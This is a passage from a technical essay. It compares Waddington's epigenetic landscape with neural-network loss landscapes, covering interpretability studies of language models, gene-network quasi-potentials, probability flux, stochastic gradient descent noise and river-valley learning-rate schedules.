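*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) later followed the pattern through training. It treats each token in its context as a cell and the token's sixteen susceptibilities, one for each head, as a gene expression profile. The team plotted these profiles at four checkpoints with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to a few while trying to keep neighbours together. At step 900, the different kinds of token were mostly mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, the cloud of points thickened and repeated sequences moved to one side. A previously unknown structure also appeared, which the team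 named the "spacing fin". It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before.

The four runs ended with similar overall layouts, although different heads were responsible in each. Wang and colleagues suggest that the data and architecture determine the overall layout and that the details vary by chance between runs. This is plausible, but four runs of one design cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. The fin probably also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which here produced many separate spaces. UMAP can also distort distances.

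In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found a much finer structure in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They grouped 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities and obtained 510 clusters, such as opening brackets in mathematical functions or words that introduce a logical conclusion. About half of the clusters matched features that a different method had found in a larger model of the same family. The tokens in these clusters also stayed grouped in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights.

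All of these measurements predict what a change in the data would do. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the weighting of the data and retrained the networks. They identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit and gave them zero, normal, double or quadruple weight in the loss, training four models at each setting. With zero weight, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. With greater weight it formed sooner, and the models with quadruple weight often had three induction heads, while those with normal weight usually had one. This is good evidence that particular data cause a particular structure, at least in a model of this size.

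Their second experiment bears more directly on the shape of valleys. Networks had to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could score perfectly either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing on the omitted strings showed which rule a network had learned, since a network that only counts accepts them all. Wang and Murfet report from earlier work that the share of networks learning each rule depends on architecture, regularisation and the random starting weights.

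They retrained 100 networks on each of three datasets. On the original data, most networks learned to count, and the average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.31. Adding strings correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end reduced it to 0.004, so every network learned to count. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses raised it to about 0.50. Both rules give the right answer on all the added strings, so the new data ruled out neither solution. As with the two agreeing examples above, the valley floors stayed at the same height while the surface around them changed.

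Wang and Murfet had predicted these shifts from the local learning coefficient, the measure of degeneracy introduced earlier. When two solutions have equal loss, their theory favours the one with the lower coefficient. The theory relies on their hypothesis that SGD favours the same solutions as an idealized statistical learner. The first set of added strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, as planned. The second was meant to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but it lowered both, and the nesting solution's by more. The networks therefore moved in the predicted direction but not for the predicted reason, so the method seems better at finding influential data than at explaining their influence. The researchers suggest that their calculation, which is exact only for very small changes, may not extend to changes of this size.

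### Ropes the cell carries with it

In Waddington's picture, gene products are both the ropes that shape the surface and the coordinates of the ball. If a biologist injects a gene product into a cell, it is therefore unclear whether the ball has moved or the surface has changed. In neural network training the distinction is clear, because editing the weights moves the ball, while editing the data or the architecture changes the surface.

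In the one-gene example, the amount x is the position of the ball, while the strength a shapes the ground. If the ropes likewise stand for interaction strengths instead of amounts, no quantity has to be both the ball's position and part of what shapes the ground. These strengths depend largely on DNA sequences, which stay nearly constant while an embryo develops, much as a dataset stays constant during a simple training run.

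A cell carries its DNA wherever it goes. Fusco and colleagues note that Waddington's surface looks external to the marble, although the cell's own characteristics determine the slope. Tissue grafted into another part of an embryo keeps its interaction strengths but receives new signals. A network moved to a new dataset keeps its weights and architecture, but the old data no longer shape its loss landscape. The separation between network and data is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the network's own behaviour generates much of its training data.

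### The genome as a trained model

Mitchell and Cheney draw a different comparison between biology and machine learning, in which evolution corresponds to training. Their model is the variational autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and the decoder expands them into an image again. After training on pictures of horses, the decoder can produce pictures of new horses that differ in their details. In their analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder. The genome is far too small to specify the position and type of every cell, so it must hold a compressed description, as the latent variables do.

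On this account, Waddington's pegs and ropes are the latent variables. They form a network whose weights are the affinities between regulatory molecules and the stretches of DNA or RNA they bind. Natural selection adjusts these weights over many generations, and each embryo inherits them already set. The two accounts therefore match the same parts of biology with different parts of machine learning. The table extends each account slightly to cover parts that its proponents do not discuss.

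| In biology | If training is like development (Hoogland) | If training is like evolution (Mitchell and Cheney) |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction strengths in the DNA | Training data and architecture | Weights |
| Amounts of gene products in a cell | Weights | Activity inside the network as it produces an output |
| Development of one embryo | One training run | Production of one output |
| Natural selection | The engineer's choice of data and design | Training |

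In the evolutionary version, a single mutation often does little because most traits depend on many genes, just as most outputs of a network depend on many weights. This version also offers an explanation of how selection can change one trait without disturbing the rest, even if every gene's ropes pull on many parts of the sheet. Mitchell and Cheney point to image-generating networks in which a user can change the age of a face without changing its other features, because different combinations of latent variables control different features. They suggest that genomes may be organized similarly, which would explain how breeders can select for one trait at a time.

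They also set limits to the analogy. An embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, which changes which parts of the genome are accessible. Engineers train each new model from scratch, whereas an organism inherits the result of its ancestors' evolution. The genome also has two roles in their account. In an autoencoder, the latent variables describe one image and all images share the weights, but the genome has to supply both. Mitchell and Cheney even suggest that the analogy with Waddington's landscape may be formally correct. That is doubtful for a standard autoencoder, whose decoder computes an image in a fixed series of steps rather than by moving downhill on a surface. A Hopfield network is a closer match because it settles step by step into a low-energy state.

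Mitchell and Cheney distinguish Waddington's landscape, which guides development, from Sewall Wright's fitness landscape. If training corresponds to evolution, then the loss landscape corresponds to Wright's landscape turned upside down, and Waddington's landscape corresponds to a surface that guides the activity of a network whose weights are already fixed.

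## Cell dynamics that no height function fully describes

A landscape describes a gene regulatory network exactly only if a single surface accounts for the rates at which all the gene products change. Most networks have no such surface, so biologists have several methods for constructing an approximate one.

### Why two genes rarely share a slope

Let x and y be the amounts of two gene products, and let them change at the rates

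dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = g(x, y)

Together the two rates form an arrow F = (f, g) at every point of the state space. A potential V exists if f is minus the slope of V in the x direction and g is minus its slope in the y direction. On any smooth surface, the x-slope changes with y exactly as fast as the y-slope changes with x. The effect of y on the rate of x must therefore equal the effect of x on the rate of y at every point:

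∂f/∂y = ∂g/∂x

*A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification* gives this condition and notes that two genes regulating each other will generally fail it. If x activates y while y represses x, the two effects have opposite signs. Even two genes that repress each other by the same formula fail it almost everywhere, since the chemistry does not require the two effects to be equal in size. For example, when f = 1/(1 + y²) − x and g = 1/(1 + x²) − y, at x = 1 and y = 2 a small increase in y lowers the rate of x by 0.16 per unit, while a small increase in x lowers the rate of y by 0.5 per unit.

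A biologist can still write F as the slope of some surface U plus a remainder. Any smooth surface will do, because the remainder is whatever the slope leaves unexplained, so choosing one requires a further condition. In *Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems*, Zhou, Aliyu and colleagues (2012) ask that a useful surface fall along every path a cell takes without noise, until the cell reaches an attractor. Mathematicians call a height with this property a Lyapunov function. They also ask that the surface give the rate at which noise carries cells from one attractor to another.

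### Height from the steady-state distribution

Many molecules are present in a cell in small numbers, so their amounts fluctuate. Suppose that noise of equal strength acts on x and y, adding a variance of 2ε per unit of time to each. The physicist Jin Wang and colleagues use the logarithmic height described earlier,

U = −ln P

where P is the probability density of each state in the steady distribution.

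The equation for P also gives the part of the motion that this surface omits. At each point, probability moves with the arrow F and also spreads from crowded states to sparse ones. The net flow is the probability flux

J = F·P − ε∇P

where ∇P is the list of slopes of P. In the steady state, as much probability enters each small region as leaves it. That does not require J to be zero, since probability can circulate. Dividing by P and rearranging gives

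F = −ε∇U + J/P

with a slope term and a flux term. If F is the slope of a true potential V, then P is proportional to exp(−V/ε), the flux vanishes, and U is V/ε plus a constant. The construction therefore recovers a potential where there is one. This depends on the noise being equal in all directions. Unequal noise can drive a flux even when F is an exact slope, which will matter for stochastic gradient descent.

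*Modeling the epigenetic attractors landscape* reports that researchers have applied this decomposition to specific developmental processes more often than any other, including in the 2011 model of differentiation in which development and reprogramming follow different paths. But Zhou and Li (2015), in *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor*, warn that solving for P directly quickly requires too much computation, even with only four variables, so for larger networks researchers simulate many noisy cells or simplify the equations. In real tissue, cells also divide and die, and the population equation in Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis*, has a term for this. A state may be common because cells multiply there, and −ln P would then show a hollow even if nothing in the gene network holds cells in that state.

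### A bowl that hides a rotation

A linear system shows how much a surface can leave out. Let

dx = (−x − ωy) dt + noise

dy = (ωx − y) dt + noise

with equal noise in both directions. Without the noise, the state approaches the origin while turning around it at ω radians per unit of time. The effect of y on the rate of x is −ω and the effect of x on the rate of y is ω, so a potential exists only when ω = 0.

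The steady-state distribution is a round hump, and its height function is

U = (x² + y²)/(2ε) + constant

in which ω does not appear. The rotation carries states around circles on which P is constant, so every state that leaves a point makes room for an equally common one from behind. The flux term does depend on ω. It is (−ωy, ωx), an anticlockwise circulation when ω is positive. At the point (1, 0) with ω = 3, the slope term is (−1, 0) and the flux term is (0, 3), so the state moves sideways three times as fast as it moves downhill. It completes a lap in about 2.1 units of time on average.

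Measurements of a million cells at one moment would look the same for ω = 3, ω = −3 and no rotation. Inferring the flux therefore requires information about movement as well as position. The surface accurately shows where the cells are, but someone who saw only the bowl would expect them to drift straight to the bottom.

### Height as the cost of a climb

The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell based their quasi-potential on how hard it is for noise to push a system out of an attractor. They give each possible path a cost, called its action. With equal noise in all directions, it is

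S = ¼ ∫ |velocity − F|² dt

The action S of a path is zero if the path follows F, and it grows as the path's velocity departs further from F. When the noise is weak, the probability that a system stays close to a given path is roughly exp(−S/ε). The quasi-potential of a state is the lowest action of any path from the attractor to that state, however long the path takes.

In the rotating example with ω = 3, climbing from the origin to (1, 0) straight along the x axis requires an action of at least 1.04, because the noise has to cancel the rotation all the way. If the noise pushes only outwards and the rotation carries the state round, the action is 0.5, which is the minimum for every ω. The quasi-potential is therefore (x² + y²)/2, the same bowl as before.

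The most likely climb spirals anticlockwise, and so does the descent. Retracing the descent would mean turning clockwise. In general, Zhou and Li show that the slope term changes sign on the most likely climb but the remainder does not, so the routes up and down differ whenever there is a remainder. Li and Wang (2013), in *Quantifying Cell Fate Decisions for Differentiation and Reprogramming*, computed such routes for a human stem-cell network of 52 genes, with one basin for stem cells and another for differentiated cells. The flux pulled both routes away from the steepest descent, and reprogramming did not retrace differentiation. At least in a model, then, flux provides a mechanism for why reprogramming may not be development in reverse, the doubt raised earlier.

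Zhou and Li also connect the two surfaces, with ε times −ln P approaching the quasi-potential as the noise goes to zero. At any fixed noise level the two can differ, as one of their examples shows. It amounts to the rotating system with ω = −y, so the state turns clockwise above the x axis and anticlockwise below it, which pushes it towards positive x in both halves. The quasi-potential is still the round bowl, because the turning never changes the distance from the origin. But x now changes at the average rate −x + y². This rate must average zero in the steady state, so the average of x equals the average of y², which is positive. The distribution therefore leans towards positive x, and for weak noise the lowest point of −ln P lies near x = ε instead of at the origin.

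A cell released without noise at that lowest point moves to the origin, which is uphill on the surface. Zhou and colleagues criticize −ln P in general for this reason, since it need not decrease along a cell's path. Reducing the noise would fix this, but they point out that with too little noise cells stop crossing between attractors, and P then describes only one basin. *Climbing Escher's stairs*, a paper on approximating landscapes for systems with many variables, likewise cautions that cells on probability-based surfaces do not generally move like marbles rolling downhill.

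When there are several attractors, the quasi-potential depends on which one it is computed from. For example, the one-gene surface x⁴/4 − x²/2 has hollows at −1 and 1. Starting from −1, the quasi-potential rises to 1/4 at the ridge and stays there all the way to 1, because moving downhill needs no noise. The computed surface therefore has a plateau where the second hollow should be. Zhou and Li describe a fix, which is to compute a surface from each attractor, keep only the part within its own basin, and join the parts at the lowest pass. In this example, that restores the original surface. They consider the joined version the better counterpart of Waddington's landscape, since a cell's molecules fix its noise and an observer who waits long enough will see it change basins. However, a tissue that forms in a few days may finish forming before such a change occurs.

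### Height added up along a path

*A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification* builds its surface without using noise. A computer follows a cell along its path and changes the height at each small step by

ΔV = −(f Δx + g Δy)

Over a short time Δt, the cell moves by Δx = f Δt and Δy = g Δt. The height therefore falls by (f² + g²)Δt, which is the cell's speed squared times Δt, so it keeps falling as long as the cell is moving.

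Each run begins at an arbitrary height, so the runs must be aligned. Runs that end at the same attractor must end at the same height, and runs that start next to each other on opposite sides of a separatrix must start at the same height. Filling in the gaps between the aligned paths then gives a continuous surface.

The study tested this surface with 1,000 simulated noisy cells, all starting in one of three attractors of a two-gene circuit. As the genes' responses became more switch-like, the ridges rose and fewer cells escaped, although the attractors stayed about the same distance apart. This is evidence that ridges on this surface can indicate barriers, but it does not show that their heights measure how hard the barriers are to cross.

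The rotating example suggests that heights calculated by adding up squared speed along a path do not, in general, measure how hard it is for noise to push the state outwards. The squared speed in that example is (1 + ω²)(x² + y²), and adding it up along the path to the origin gives a height of (1 + ω²)(x² + y²)/2. With ω = 3, the bowl is ten times as deep as with no rotation because the method counts sideways motion as descent, but noise can push the state outwards just as easily.

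Zhou and colleagues object that this surface represents neither Lyapunov stability nor transition rates. The example supports their objection about transition rates but not the one about stability, because the height falls along every path.

| Surface | What the height measures | Height at distance r from the origin in the rotating example (ε = 1, ω = 3) | Does a cell without noise always go downhill? |
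|---|---|---|---|
| −ln P | How rare a state is | r²/2 | Not in general |
| Freidlin–Wentzell quasi-potential | Lowest cost of reaching a state from an attractor | r²/2 | Yes, except that a cycle is level |
| Sum along trajectories | Squared speed added up on the way to rest | 5r² | Yes, within a basin |

### The case that the landscape is real

Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, give the landscape picture its best defence. They consider systems with a finite number of rest points, no cycles and no chaos, whose overall pattern of paths stays the same under small changes to the equations. This last requirement suits embryos, which develop reliably despite disturbances, and it excludes only special cases that need fine tuning.

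Every such system has a Lyapunov function. If we draw an arrow from one rest point to another whenever a path leads from the first to the second, a theorem guarantees that the arrows never form a loop. We can therefore give each rest point a height so that every arrow points down, and then extend the heights over the whole state space.

The defence goes further with the help of a metric, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles at each point. The steepest way down is the direction that loses the most height per unit of distance. If a step to the east counts as longer than an equal step to the north, the steepest direction swings towards north or south. In symbols, the motion is

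dx/dt = −G⁻¹∇V

where x now stands for the whole state and the matrix G encodes the metric. A metric can turn the direction of descent by any angle short of 90 degrees. Motion that always loses height is therefore steepest descent under some metric, except possibly at the rest points.

In the rotating example with ω = 3, the arrow F points about 72 degrees away from the bottom of the bowl. Away from the origin, a suitable metric makes F the direction of steepest descent. No smooth metric works at the origin, because motion down a gradient cannot spiral into a rest point. Rand and colleagues therefore change the equations inside a disc around the rest point. The disc can be arbitrarily small, and the cell still ends up in the same place.

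They conclude that Waddington's metaphor is "literally true", which is fair for the direction of development, but the theorem gives much less information about depth. No arrow joins two attractors, so either can be the lower one, and the height need not indicate which fate is more common or harder to leave. The quasi-potential does fix the depths, but only by taking the noise into account. Reducing a network to its geometry also makes the model harder to interpret, since it usually leaves a few abstract variables that no longer correspond to particular genes.

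### One surface, two destinations

Sáez, Briscoe and Rand (2022), in *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, show what goes wrong when a biologist keeps the surface and forgets the metric. Their example has the height

V = x³ − 2xy² − 0.4x² − 3x − y + (x⁴ + y⁴)/4

It has three hollows. The one near (−2.9, 0.1) can stand for a progenitor cell, and the ones near (2.1, 2.9) and (2.0, −2.8) for two differentiated types. A cell leaves the progenitor hollow through a saddle near (−1.1, 0.2).

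They combine this surface with two metrics, each constant across the surface. Both matrices have 1s on the diagonal, and the off-diagonal entries are −0.6 in one and 0.6 in the other. A cell that has just crossed the saddle ends in the upper hollow, near (2.1, 2.9), with −0.6 and in the lower one with 0.6. The two systems have the same hollows, saddles and heights, and every path goes downhill in both.

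A biologist therefore could not use a drawing of the surface to predict what the progenitor becomes. This is a stronger limit than the missing rotation in the bowl, where the cell still reached the predicted resting place. Because of this limit, Sáez and colleagues recommend fitting the whole dynamical system to data, including the routes that lead out of the saddles, and they use those routes to classify the types of cell decision.

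The same argument applies to a loss landscape, even though its height is known exactly. Plain gradient descent uses the ordinary metric, in which a unit change in any weight counts as the same distance. An optimiser that rescales the gradient differently for each weight changes the metric but not the loss. Two such optimisers could leave the same saddle and reach different minima.

### Systems that return to where they started

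Oscillations are the clearest case where the landscape fails. A dividing cell passes through a repeating cycle of states, and many cells keep a daily rhythm. Neither process can be a steady descent. Zhou and Li show that the quasi-potential must be constant around a stable cycle, so the surface resembles a moat with a level floor. Its shape does not explain why the cell moves along the moat, in which direction or how fast.

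A simple example is a particle that travels around a circle of length 1 at speed 1, with some noise. The particle is equally likely to be anywhere, so −ln P and the quasi-potential are both flat, even though the two directions are not equivalent. A lap forwards has an action of zero, while a lap backwards has an action of at least 1, which makes it very improbable when the noise is weak. In a more realistic model with noise of finite size, −ln P generally varies around the cycle and is lower where the system lingers. A pit in the circular moat can therefore mark a slow phase of the cell cycle rather than a resting state.

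Rand and colleagues exclude cycles from their analysis, and Sáez and colleagues restrict theirs to decisions between rest points. They acknowledge that some development involves oscillation, including the process that divides the early vertebrate body into segments. Vittadello and colleagues regard the omission as serious even for ordinary differentiation, because a cell's progress through its division cycle can influence its fate. They propose starting from random dynamical systems, which cover noisy and changing rules of motion and do not assume a surface.

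Other papers keep the surface as an approximation. *Approximate Bayesian computation for inferring Waddington landscapes from single-cell data* fits landscapes to measurements of cells but calls them quasi-potentials, to make clear that they don't capture oscillations and other clock-like processes. That seems reasonable for a tissue whose cells mostly settle into stable states. *Transition state characteristics during cell differentiation* found that, in a model of stem cells, the low points, high points and saddles of the landscape matched the rest points of the dynamics, and the local curvature matched how quickly the system moved towards or away from them. The landscape still missed part of the motion, because the dynamics generally include a non-gradient component.

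## How stochastic gradient descent moves through a loss valley

A cell's motion usually includes a component that can't be explained as movement down a surface. Gradient flow has no such component, because it is downhill motion by definition. Engineers instead train large networks with finite steps, random batches, momentum and adaptive rescaling, each of which adds a component to the motion that doesn't come from the slope.

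### Four departures from downhill motion

A simple valley has one weight, w, and the loss ½kw², where k measures how steep the walls are. Each step subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, η, which moves the weight from w to (1 − ηk)w. With k = 1 and η = 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the floor. With η = 1.5, the weight lands on the opposite wall, half as far from the floor, and zigzags down. With η = 2.5, it lands one and a half times as far away and climbs higher at every step. Gradient descent therefore reaches the floor only if k is less than 2/η.

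Random batches add noise to the gradient, so the next step usually moves even a weight that is exactly on the valley floor. The weight therefore keeps moving around near the floor.

With momentum, the optimiser also keeps a velocity. Each step multiplies the velocity by a number β, often 0.9, subtracts the gradient, and then moves the weights by η times the result. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) approximates this with the equation for a ball with mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β that rolls over the loss surface under random pushes. The weights can therefore overshoot the valley floor, which they cannot do under gradient flow. By this equation, a network with η = 0.0001 and β = 0.9 overshoots in every direction where k is above about 26.

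Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. This changes the metric, as in the example with one surface and two destinations, but here the metric keeps changing during training. With momentum or Adam, the weights are not the system's complete state, because the next step also depends on the velocities or running averages.

### When batch noise makes the weights circulate

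Even plain SGD with tiny steps can have a probability flux. Near a minimum, let the vector w hold each weight's distance from it. The loss is then ½wᵀHw, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records the steepness of the valley in every direction. Measure time so that one unit is 1/η steps. The weights then approximately follow

dw = −Hw dt + noise

where the noise adds a covariance of 2C per unit of time. If the gradient of a batch has covariance S, then C = ηS/2, so larger batches and lower learning rates both reduce it.

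Let Σ be the covariance of the weights themselves. In a short time dt, the slope changes it by −(HΣ + ΣH)dt and the noise adds 2C dt. In a steady state these cancel:

HΣ + ΣH = 2C

The steady distribution P is a bell curve with covariance Σ, for which ∇P = −Σ⁻¹wP. The flux is therefore

J = −HwP − C∇P = −(HΣ − C)Σ⁻¹wP

The flux vanishes exactly when H and C commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order. Replacing C with ½(HΣ + ΣH) turns the bracket into ½(HΣ − ΣH), so the flux vanishes only when H and Σ commute. In that case C = HΣ, which also commutes with H. Conversely, if H and C commute, Σ = H⁻¹C solves the equation, and it is the only solution when the valley curves upwards in every direction. This Σ commutes with H, so the flux vanishes.

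For an example in which they do not, let

H = [[1, 0], [0, 4]] and C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

The second weight has walls four times as steep as the first, and the pushes on the two weights tend to have the same sign. Since H is diagonal, each entry of Σ is twice the matching entry of C divided by the sum of the two steepnesses, which gives

Σ = [[1, 0.2], [0.2, 0.25]] and HΣ − C = [[0, −0.3], [0.3, 0]]

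The second matrix isn't zero, so the weights circulate. Noise tends to push them out along the diagonal, to a point such as (1, 1). The loss is steeper along the second weight, so that weight falls back first, bringing the weights near (1, 0), and the first weight follows more slowly. On average, the weights circulate clockwise, going out by one route and returning by another. In the rotating cell model, the rotation was part of the rule of motion. Here, the weights would move exactly down the slope without noise, so the circulation comes entirely from the noise.

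The flux is slow in this example. It would take about 9.6 units of time to complete a lap, while the slope pulls the two weights back in about 1 and 0.25 units. Rescaling each weight by its own noise, roughly as Adam does near a minimum, would not remove the flux, because the two weights are equally noisy.

Even when the flux is zero, −ln P can differ from the loss. If C is diag(1, 4), it commutes with H and the flux is zero, but Σ is the identity matrix. The weights then spread equally far in both directions, although the loss is four times as steep in one of them. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, prove that the steady distribution reproduces the loss only if the noise is equal in all directions.

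### What researchers found in trained networks

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small image classifiers and found nearly all of it in a few directions, numbering between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. They then trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. After discarding the first 1,000 epochs, they found slow periodic components and correlations over long intervals in the weights, which they took as a sign that the weights travel in closed loops.

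The measurements of the noise are convincing, but the evidence for loops is weaker. Slow movement along nearly flat directions could also produce long correlations. Chaudhari and Soatto illustrate the loops by adding a rotating force to the surface (x² − 1)²/4 + y²/2, which is also the loss of the toy network with two hollows. When the force is strong, the system circles the saddle instead of settling in a hollow. But the force they add isn't the slope of any loss, and the noise in their example is equal in all directions. According to their theorem, training on a real loss with such noise would produce no rotation.

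Kunin and colleagues studied larger networks. They took five fully trained image classifiers and continued training them for ten more epochs. The networks kept moving at a nearly constant speed and drifted further from where they had started, although their performance had converged. In one of them, ResNet-18, the weights spread about equally far in two directions, although one was about six times as steep as the other. The example with C = diag(1, 4) behaves the same way, and Kunin and colleagues assume that C is proportional to H. That assumption holds exactly for linear regression when the size of the errors doesn't depend on the inputs.

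If C is proportional to H, there is no flux among the weights. Kunin and colleagues still saw noisy rotation when they plotted position against velocity, which they describe as a probability current. A weight on a spring in warm air traces similar loops at thermal equilibrium because it has inertia. Their plots are good evidence that momentum matters, but they don't show whether the weights circulate among themselves. Kunin and colleagues also dispute that the path forms closed loops. They expect it to fill a surface without ever closing, because different directions oscillate at unrelated rates.

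Feng and Tu reported a stranger pattern in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020). The weights varied least in the directions where the loss was flattest, whereas a physicist would expect the opposite. They measured flatness by the width F of the valley between the two points where the loss reaches about 2.7 times its minimum. As *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarizes the result, the variance was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴. In a quadratic valley, F is proportional to 1/√k, and the steady-state equation gives a variance of C/k along each direction. The three patterns then correspond to different kinds of noise:

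| Noise along a direction of steepness k | Variance of the weights | In terms of the width F |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every direction | Proportional to 1/k | F² |
| Proportional to k (Kunin and colleagues) | The same in every direction | F⁰ |
| Proportional to k³ | Proportional to k² | F⁻⁴ (Feng and Tu) |

In *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium*, Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues (2023) suggest a possible source of noise proportional to k³. Programs often shuffle the data and use each example exactly once per epoch. The batches' errors then cancel by the end of the epoch, except to the extent that the slope changed as the weights moved. The slope changes least along flat directions, so the errors cancel most completely there. In their approximation, the noise per epoch is proportional to HCH. If C is proportional to H, the noise is proportional to H³, which matches Feng and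 Tu's exponent. The match holds only for small steps and for weights recorded once per epoch, but it makes shuffling a plausible part of the explanation.

Adhikari and colleagues also built a different training method that shows the same inverse pattern but has no flux, so the pattern is not evidence of circulation. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports an inverse pattern with noise from dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

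Their evidence for flux itself comes from a two-neuron regression network and a handwritten-digit classifier. For each stretch of training, they calculated the entropy production, which measures how much more likely the stretch is than its reverse. At equilibrium this is always zero. With a flux, a value of −s should in theory be exp(−s) times as likely as a value of s, and their simulations agreed. This is the most direct test of the four, but it used small networks that had reached a steady state. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that most rigorous work on the subject still replaces SGD's separate steps with a continuous equation.

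### A river at the bottom of the valley

Many engineers now train language models with a schedule called warmup-stable-decay. After a short warm-up, the learning rate stays high for most of the run, then falls quickly at the end. The loss improves so slowly during the stable phase that training seems to have stalled, but the loss drops sharply once the learning rate falls.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose that the loss has the shape of a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downstream. The simplest example has the loss

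L = ½ky² − cx

where y is the distance from the river and x the distance along it. Each step moves the weights downstream by ηc, however much they bounce across the valley. If the gradient in the y direction has noise of variance σ², each step multiplies the variance of y by (1 − ηk)² and adds η²σ². In the steady state the variance is ησ²/(k(2 − ηk)), which adds

ησ²/(2(2 − ηk)) ≈ ησ²/4

to the average loss when ηk is small. The steepness k drops out of the approximate formula because steeper walls keep the weights closer to the river but make each unit of distance more costly. The theorem that Wen and colleagues prove for straight rivers gives ησ²/2 for each steep direction. That is twice as much, probably because it omits the ½ in the loss, but it depends on the learning rate in the same way.

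Suppose k = 1, c = 0.01 and σ² = 1, and a fast run uses a learning rate of 0.1 while a slow run uses 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the fast run has lowered the river's loss by 0.01, but bouncing adds about 0.025, so its average loss is 0.015. The slow run has lowered the river's loss by only 0.001, but it bounces less, so its average loss is 0.0015. An engineer comparing the two loss curves would prefer the slow run until they cross at about step 2,500. If the engineer cuts the fast run's learning rate to 0.01 at step 1,000, the bouncing dies down within about 200 steps and the loss falls by roughly 0.022. That drop is more than twice the reduction from moving along the river in the first 1,000 steps, and it leaves the fast run with a much lower loss than the slow one.

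Wen and colleagues tested the idea on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate and calculated the loss along the straight line between checkpoints saved after 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would between points on opposite walls. When they lowered the learning rate over the same interval, the loss fell smoothly from one checkpoint to the other. *AMUSE* (2026) summarizes a separate result that also supports the idea, in which updates only along the steepest directions fail to reduce the loss, while updates confined to the flatter ones still reduce it.

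All of this could happen with a straight river. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) argues that a long, convex valley with walls of varying steepness fits the picture, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that a simple convex model predicts the shape of the loss curve. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) offers plots of the loss surface as strong evidence for a river valley. But the plots' axes come from the training path, so they show little beyond that path's surroundings.

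Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable text is. They imagine a language in which the name of a city precedes the name of one of its inhabitants. Once a network has learned the right probabilities, it is at a minimum, where the total curvature of the loss for one city is 1 − Σp², with p the probability of each name. If 95% of a city's people share one name and 5% share another, this is about 0.1. If four names are equally common, it is 0.75. Predictable facts would then lie along the river and uncertain choices would form the walls, with the network following the river while the learning rate is high. This explains their artificial language well, but it remains a hypothesis for real text.

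*Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) concludes that, when the river is very flat and turns slowly, momentum speeds up training mainly by allowing a larger learning rate. Kunin and colleagues, however, found that a larger learning rate made networks wander away more slowly. The two results are compatible because Kunin and colleagues studied networks whose performance had already converged, while Wen and colleagues assume a river that still slopes down.

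### Valleys that narrow

In the toy valley, the walls are equally steep along the valley's whole length. If k instead depends on x, the slope along the river contains the extra term ½k′(x)y², where k′(x) is the rate at which the walls steepen downstream. Since y² is never negative, bouncing in either direction pushes the weights towards wider parts of the valley. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) expresses this as an effective height along the river, which depends on the width of the valley as well as the height of the floor. If the valley narrows downstream, bouncing slows progress, and a high learning rate loses some of its advantage.

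The same push explains an effect that occurs even without batch noise. The sharpness is the steepest curvature of the loss at the current weights. In a fixed quadratic valley, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) notes that gradient descent on the whole dataset typically runs with the sharpness at this limit, a regime called the edge of stability.

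Sharpness tends to rise during training. Once it passes 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the weights jump from one valley wall to the other, further each time. The growing jumps push the weights towards less sharp regions until the sharpness falls below 2/η, and then the jumps shrink. If the valley floor had only one direction, progress would stop where this push balanced the downhill slope along the floor. A real network's valley floor has many directions, and the weights can keep moving along those that do not increase the sharpness.

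In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen and colleagues describe an optimiser's path, averaged over its oscillations, with a differential equation called a central flow. For gradient descent at the edge of stability, the flow follows the downhill slope of the loss, minus the part that would raise the sharpness above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The flow still goes downhill, but not by the steepest route, and its route depends on η. Two runs without noise can therefore start from the same weights on the same loss surface and take different paths because their learning rates differ.

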